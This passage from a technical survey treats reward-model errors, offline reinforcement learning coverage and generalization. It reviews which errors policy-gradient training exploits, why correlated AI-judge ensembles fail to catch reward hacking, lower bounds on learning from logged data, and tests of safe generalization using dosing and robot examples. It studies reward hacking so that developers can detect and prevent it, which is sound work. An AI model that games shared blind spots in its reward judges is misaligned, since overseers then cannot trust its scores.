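Training by policy gradient doesn't search for high scores in the same way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts reward errors by their effect on this kind of training. As mentioned earlier, errors on initially improbable responses have little effect. The theorem behind that finding holds for a fixed training time T, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. For a softmax policy with features of length at most 1, and reward errors of at most 1, the wrongly scored responses change the policy by at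 most δ (in total variation distance) if their initial probability is no more than

2δ / e^(10T)

For δ = 0.01, this limit is about 10⁻⁶ at T = 1 and 4 × 10⁻²⁴ at T = 5. The theorem explains why short training can leave a reward model's worst errors undiscovered, but gives little assurance about long training.

Errors are also usually harmless if the mistaken score is below the policy's current average, because training then makes the response less likely. The exception is when the response is very good, because the policy then produces it less often.

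Some errors even help, such as scoring a mediocre response too low. If that response is much more common than the best one, its probability can rise first and delay progress, by the same mechanism that made REINFORCE lose the best response earlier. Scoring it too low prevents this delay. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy trained on these true rewards first settled on the mediocre response, but when that response's reward was wrongly set to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough.

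Rewarding partly correct answers can also cause this problem. The same study trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half a point for following each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both.

If researchers knew which errors matter, they could predict which reward model will train the best policy. The study tested this with four language models and 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The usual measure, the share of comparisons a reward model ranks correctly, predicted the results poorly. Ignoring mistakes on responses that score below the policy's average usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help.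 Researchers can't yet use the theory of how errors can be harmless to identify the harmless errors in a real reward model.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Another defence is to average several reward models or AI judges, in the hope that a response can't fool them all. Judges with different architectures or training might disagree about responses missing from the data, and their disagreement could then serve as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this works. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

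σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

In their tests, four judges reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. If the judges have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance only as much as about 1.8 independent ones.

Disagreement among judges can't reveal errors they all share. If every judge gives an invented life story a 2, the story may deserve a 2, or every judge may be wrong by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all scores unchanged. A developer therefore needs outside evidence of quality, such as results from an automatic checker or human labels. If the judges all learned from data without invented stories, the ensemble can't supply that evidence.

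In the main experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of all five judges' scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, about three percentage points more than single judges managed on average. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only about 3% of problems in one attempt, so these figures may not carry over to stronger models.

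### Worst cases and typical cases

Afrin and Shihab also bound the regret of picking the best of N responses, and their bound grows with √(log N) instead of √N. They assume errors have thin tails, meaning large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of some fixed width. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and N = 8,192, the chosen response's expected error is then at most 0.21. Without that assumption, the worst-case term ε√N is 4.5, which is too large to be informative for rewards between 0 and 1.

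Whether behaviour is typical or worst-case therefore depends mainly on how the reward model's errors are distributed. They may be spread thinly over all responses or concentrated on a few rare ones, which a search will eventually find. Gaps in coverage can produce concentrated errors because no ratings correct the reward model there.

The optimizer also matters. Best-of-8,192 can't exceed a KL divergence of 9, while the summarization models trained by Song and colleagues reached 27 to 69. Mild results for best-of-N are therefore weak evidence of what long training might find. But policy gradients may never reach a rare error that exhaustive search would find.

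An experiment could separate these possibilities by deliberately leaving a gap in the preference data. It would need a task where the true reward is known, such as mathematics with a reliable checker, and a recognizable kind of bad response that π₀ gives about once in 1,000 samples. Experimenters would build two preference datasets of the same size, only one of which has comparisons that include such responses, and train several reward models on each. They would then measure how much each model overrates its highest-scoring response among N, for N from 1 to a million.

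If the errors are thin-tailed, this overrating would rise slowly and smoothly with N in both groups. If there is a harmful gap, the overrating would jump at around 1,000 samples, but only for reward models trained without the comparisons.

The experimenters would then use the same reward models to train policies with no penalty, a KL penalty or a chi-squared penalty, in both short and very long runs. Each method would get the same number of true labels for choosing β, and the experimenters would count bad responses separately from the average reward. If the KL-trained policies rarely gave the bad response even after long training, staying close to the reference would have made up for the missing data in that case. If the KL-trained policies gave it often and the chi-squared policies didn't, the weakness of the KL penalty would matter in practice as well as in constructed examples. To show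 how common each outcome is, the experiment would have to cover many kinds of bad response, with reference probabilities from one in 100 to one in a million, and it could still test only the gaps that someone thought to create.

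## Whether generalization can replace coverage

Penalizing a policy for choosing responses outside the data may be far too strict, because it treats every missing response as unknown, and models are fitted to predict cases that aren't in the data. An image classifier is rarely given the same photo twice, and most long chatbot answers are new, yet both systems usually work. A model with shared parameters uses what it learns from one state-action pair to predict others. On this view, developers should ask whether the data determine the model's parameters instead of counting state-action pairs.

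### Predicting a reward without data on it

Song and colleagues illustrate the point with three responses and two parameters. Each response has two features, and its reward is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second. Suppose the data contain rewards for only two of the responses:

| Response | Features | Observed reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | [1, 0] | 0 | w₁ = 0 |
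| Second | [1/2, 1/2] | 0.4 | w₂ = 0.8 |
| Third | [0, 1] | none | reward = w₂ = 0.8 |

The third response has probability zero in the data, but its reward follows from the rewards of the other two. Comparisons work as well as scores here. If 60% of raters prefer the second response to the first, the second's reward is 0.4 higher under the Bradley-Terry model, so the third's must be 0.8 higher than the first's.

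Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the best policy for these rewards gives the third response 87% of the time, the second 12% and the first 2%. Both responses in the data become less likely. Developers often see DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. Song and colleagues show that this apparent malfunction can be correct, because the probability may be moving to a better answer that raters never saw.

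They also ran a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and online training made it more likely. In another simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses although it had no information about their rewards.

### When the structure is wrong

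The prediction of 0.8 depends on the reward being linear. Suppose the three responses advise a patient to take zero, one and two tablets of a medicine. One tablet helps, but two are toxic, and the third response has a true reward of −1. For n tablets, the true reward could be 1.3n − 0.9n², while the linear model predicts 0.4n. These formulas agree at zero and one tablet, so no amount of data on the first two responses can distinguish them. The policy that recommends two tablets 87% of the time has an average true reward of −0.82, compared with −0.2 for the reference policy.

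Data on half a tablet would help reveal that the linear model is wrong, since it predicts 0.2 there and the curve gives 0.43. But another medicine could have a linear effect up to one tablet and become toxic only at higher doses. Data can't establish linearity outside the range they cover, even if they are consistent with it inside that range. Any guarantee needs an additional assumption when positivity fails, and here that assumption is linearity.

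Real reward models can generalize well in one respect and badly in another. In one case, rankings carried over from English to Ukrainian, but the level of the scores did not.

### Coverage of features

If the model's form is right, a weaker kind of coverage is enough. Write φ(s, a) for the list of features of a pair, and define the matrix

Σ_D = the average of φφᵀ over the data

with Σ_π for the same average under a policy's occupancy. For a list of weights u, the number uᵀΣ_D u is the average of (u · φ)² in the data. It is zero if the data never vary in the direction u and contain nothing else along it. When the true and learned rewards are both linear, their difference also has the form u · φ, so uᵀΣ_D u is the mean squared error on the data and uᵀΣ_π u is the error under the policy. The feature version of the concentrability coefficient is therefore

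C_φ(π) = the largest value of uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣ_D u over all u

Jiang and Xie note that C_φ can be finite when the ordinary coefficient is infinite. Suppose half of the data concern the first response and half the second. For a policy that always gives the third, the ordinary coefficient is infinite but C_φ is 10, because if the learned reward is off by e₁ and e₂ on the first two responses, it is off by 2e₂ − e₁ on the third. If the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.05, the error on the third response is therefore at most 0.05 · √10, or 0.16. For an answer that recommends ten tablets, C_φ is 362 and the error could reach 0.95. C_φ grows with distance from the data, but it doesn't account for toxicity, because it depends on the assumption of linearity.

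If the data contained only the first response, the second feature would never appear and C_φ would be infinite. Feature coverage also reduces to coverage of pairs if every pair has its own feature. Σ_D is then diagonal, with the pairs' probabilities in the data on its diagonal, and its smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest pair. A model with few features needs much less data because its pairs share them.

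Estimating a policy's *average* reward takes even less coverage. A policy that splits evenly between the first and third responses has average features of [1/2, 1/2], the same as the second response, so its average reward must also be 0.4. The errors on its two responses partly cancel. This is more useful for evaluation than for safety.

For comparison data, Kim and colleagues subtract the average features before computing the matrix, because raters' choices depend only on differences in reward. Their coverage factor never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller.

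### Why many steps are harder

In a problem with many steps, the developer has to predict values, which include rewards from later states. Feature coverage can then fail even if the model has exactly the right form. Suppose a robot moves from a lobby to a storeroom and stays there, earning the same unknown reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, the lobby is worth 0.9 times as much as the storeroom. A model with one weight w, which values the lobby at 0.9w and the storeroom at w, fits this perfectly. Recordings made in the lobby cover its only feature. But they contain only a reward of 0 and a move to the storeroom, which gives the equation

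0.9w = 0 + 0.9 · w

This is true for every w, so even unlimited recordings leave the value unknown. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work found such failures in problems with only two states.

These recordings omit the storeroom, so one might also require coverage of pairs. Even with that coverage, Jiang and Xie point out, a standard method called fitted Q-evaluation can diverge with infinite data and a one-parameter model that contains the true values. Suppose cell 1 leads to cell 2, cell 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are 0. The data cover both cells equally. The model assigns them values w and 2w, so the correct w is 0. The method starts with a guess for w, uses it to compute a target value for each cell, and refits w to those targets. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a guess of w = 1, both targets are 0.9 × 2 =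 1.8, and the best fit is w = 1.08. Each round multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 2,200 after 100 rounds.

### The lower bound of Foster and colleagues

A better method would solve the two-cell example, but Foster and colleagues prove that in other problems every method fails, even when the data cover all policies with a coverage coefficient of at most 16 and the model class contains the true value function.

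Their construction is like a robot choosing between two doors. The first leads to a hall that gives a known reward of about 3/8 per step. The second leads to a random room from a very large set of accessible rooms, and that room leads either to a hall that gives a reward of 1 per step or to one that gives none. The data also include sealed rooms, which the robot can never enter, and nobody knows which rooms are sealed. A sealed room leads either to the hall that gives no reward or to another hall, whose reward isn't in the data.

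| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are accessible | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the paying hall from an accessible room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third hall from a sealed room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recordings from all rooms that end in the paying hall | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recordings from all rooms that end in the third hall | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Recordings from all rooms that end in the hall without reward | 1/2 | 1/2 |

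The second door is worth about 1/4 per step in World A and 1/2 in World B, so the robot should take the first door in A and the second in B. But the totals in the recordings are the same in both worlds, so a developer needs repeated recordings from the same room to tell the worlds apart. These are very rare if rooms vastly outnumber recordings.

The model class doesn't help, even though it contains only two value functions and the correct one for each world is among them. Because Foster and colleagues set the third hall's reward to give sealed and accessible rooms the same value, the correct value function doesn't reveal which rooms are sealed. They prove that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10³⁰ rooms, half a billion samples are not enough.

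Foster and colleagues call the cause *over-coverage*, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. If all the recordings came from rooms the robot could reach, the share ending in the hall with the reward would be either 1/4 or 1/2, and a few dozen recordings would be enough to tell which. A robot that could try the second door itself would learn just as fast.

Real data usually comes from running a policy, so every state in it is reachable. A second theorem covers this case, where some states are still overrepresented. The required number of samples then grows with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coefficient C or with 1/(1 − γ). This limit is milder than the first theorem's. The term for C is 2^(C/32), which is only 4 at C = 64 but exceeds two billion at C = 1,000.

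Both theorems depend on random transitions. Foster and colleagues note that if every action has a fixed outcome, it is enough that the data covers all policies and the function class contains the true value function. A single-turn chat has fixed outcomes, but its data can't cover all policies with a reasonable coefficient. For robots and agents that use tools, outcomes are often random.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantees

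Several combinations of stronger assumptions avoid the problem:

| What the model class must contain | What the data must cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The true value function | All policies | No |
| The true value function | All policies, and every state that any pair can lead to | Yes |
| The update of every function in the class | All policies | Yes |
| The same, for the update under each candidate policy | One good policy, with a pessimistic method | Yes |
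| A value function and a density ratio for one good policy | That policy, with a penalty for leaving the data | Yes |

The second row would put the third hall into the recordings, and its reward would reveal which world is real.

The next two rows rely on Bellman completeness. This condition requires that updating any function in the class, by computing the reward plus the discounted value of the next state for each pair, gives a function that is also in the class. The two-cell model violates this because its update gives both cells the same value, while the model always gives cell 2 twice the value of cell 1. Jiang and Xie warn that adding functions to the class doesn't necessarily bring it closer to completeness, since each added function's update must be in the class too. A larger neural network could therefore violate the condition more severely, whereas in ordinary prediction a richer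 model can fit the truth at least as well.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves the result in the last row, using a method that fits the density ratio d^π/D directly. The result is consistent with the lower bound. In the two-door problem, the ratio for the second door is zero for every sealed room. With 1,000 rooms, half of them sealed, a class with the right ratio for every possible set of sealed rooms would need about 10²⁹⁹ functions, and the required sample size grows with the logarithm of that number. A developer who has a small class with the right ratio already knows a lot about which rooms are sealed.

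The penalty is also necessary. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, two routes are each worth 1 if the agent acts correctly at the end, but the data don't show which action is correct at the end of the second route. The true value function assigns 1 to both routes, so without the penalty the method may choose the second route, where the agent would have to guess the final action.

Developers can't easily test these assumptions on held-out data. Jiang and Xie note that most standard methods need an additional class of helper functions even to choose between two candidate value functions when one is exactly right.

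### Unseen combinations of instructions

Experiments can show whether a model generalizes in a particular setting, even if theory can't guarantee it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. That makes 64 tasks. The experimenters trained on some of them, always including every object, container and button, and tested on the rest:

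| Training tasks | Loss on training tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The loss on training tasks barely changed, so it did not indicate whether the policy would generalize. Success on an unseen task depended strongly on how many of its two-way combinations (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training. One set of 16 tasks contains each of the 48 two-way combinations exactly once. A policy trained on it succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48 tasks. With the same total number of demonstrations spread over all 64 tasks, success was 78.6%. Training on the 16 tasks violated positivity for three quarters of the instructions but barely lowered the success rate, and when demonstrations were scarce it worked better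 than training on all 64.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues first trained a policy on just four tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and button. The policy did well on those but succeeded in only 0.4% of trials on the other 60. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, success on the 60 rose to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The first policy had apparently learned the necessary skills but couldn't select the right ones when the instructions were combined differently. Because it had seen each task once by the end of the further training, the 54.7% shows how much a little coverage can add to earlier training, not how well the policy does on unseen tasks. The same further training lowered success when the policy had started from the 16-task set.

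Another task shows that the combinations that matter most are those that together determine the right action. The robot had to put one object into any container except the one it would need for a second object, so the right action for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the combinations of first object and forbidden container from 12 to 4. Success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot used the forbidden container more often. A policy that saw only the current part of the instruction generalized well in the button task, but here it lacked the information to determine which container to avoid.

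These policies all learned from simulated demonstrations by a motion planner. Training on human demonstrations of 9 of 27 tasks in another simulator gave success rates of 13.0% on unseen tasks and 11.7% on training tasks. New combinations were no harder than those used in training, but success rates this low are weak evidence of how well a competent policy would generalize.

Covering every two-way combination can also miss a danger. Suppose the objects include a metal cup, the containers include a microwave oven, and the buttons include the oven's start button. The robot can safely put the metal cup in the oven and press a different button, start the oven with a china cup inside, or press start when the metal cup is elsewhere. Only the three together cause a fire, and a 16-task set that covers every two-way combination has a three in four chance of leaving that task out. Wang and colleagues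 expect that longer tasks may require covering larger combinations.

### Testing whether a particular model generalizes safely

Evidence about unseen pairs has to come from pairs that the developer held out of training. The developer should hold out whole kinds of pairs, such as every answer that recommends two tablets, because holding out random answers would leave near copies of them in the training data. For a language model, the developer would also have to search the pretraining text, which may contain the kinds of answers missing from the preference data.

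If the developer draws 300 kinds of cases at random from a list and the model makes no harmful errors, the 3/n rule limits such errors to about 1% of the kinds on the list. But gaps in real data aren't random and often contain the most dangerous cases, so a model could pass this test and still be wrong about those cases. The test should therefore include dangerous kinds whose true outcomes a simulator or experts can provide, and these kinds should be at least as far from the training data as the cases expected in use.

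Small average errors on these pairs would not be enough, because optimization may lead a policy to the pair with the largest error. The developer should train a policy against the reward model as hard as it would in the real system, let the policy choose freely among the held-out pairs, and count the harmful choices. For a robot, the developer should do this in simulation first.

Knowledge from outside the data can also support a prediction. A pharmacologist knows that the effect of a medicine doesn't keep growing with the dose, and an engineer knows that metal can spark in a microwave oven. Experts like these can list the interactions that could cause harm, so that the developer can test each one directly. If a potentially dangerous pair hasn't been tested and there is no independent reason to trust its prediction, a high predicted reward is no evidence that the pair is safe, and the agent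 should avoid it or ask for help.
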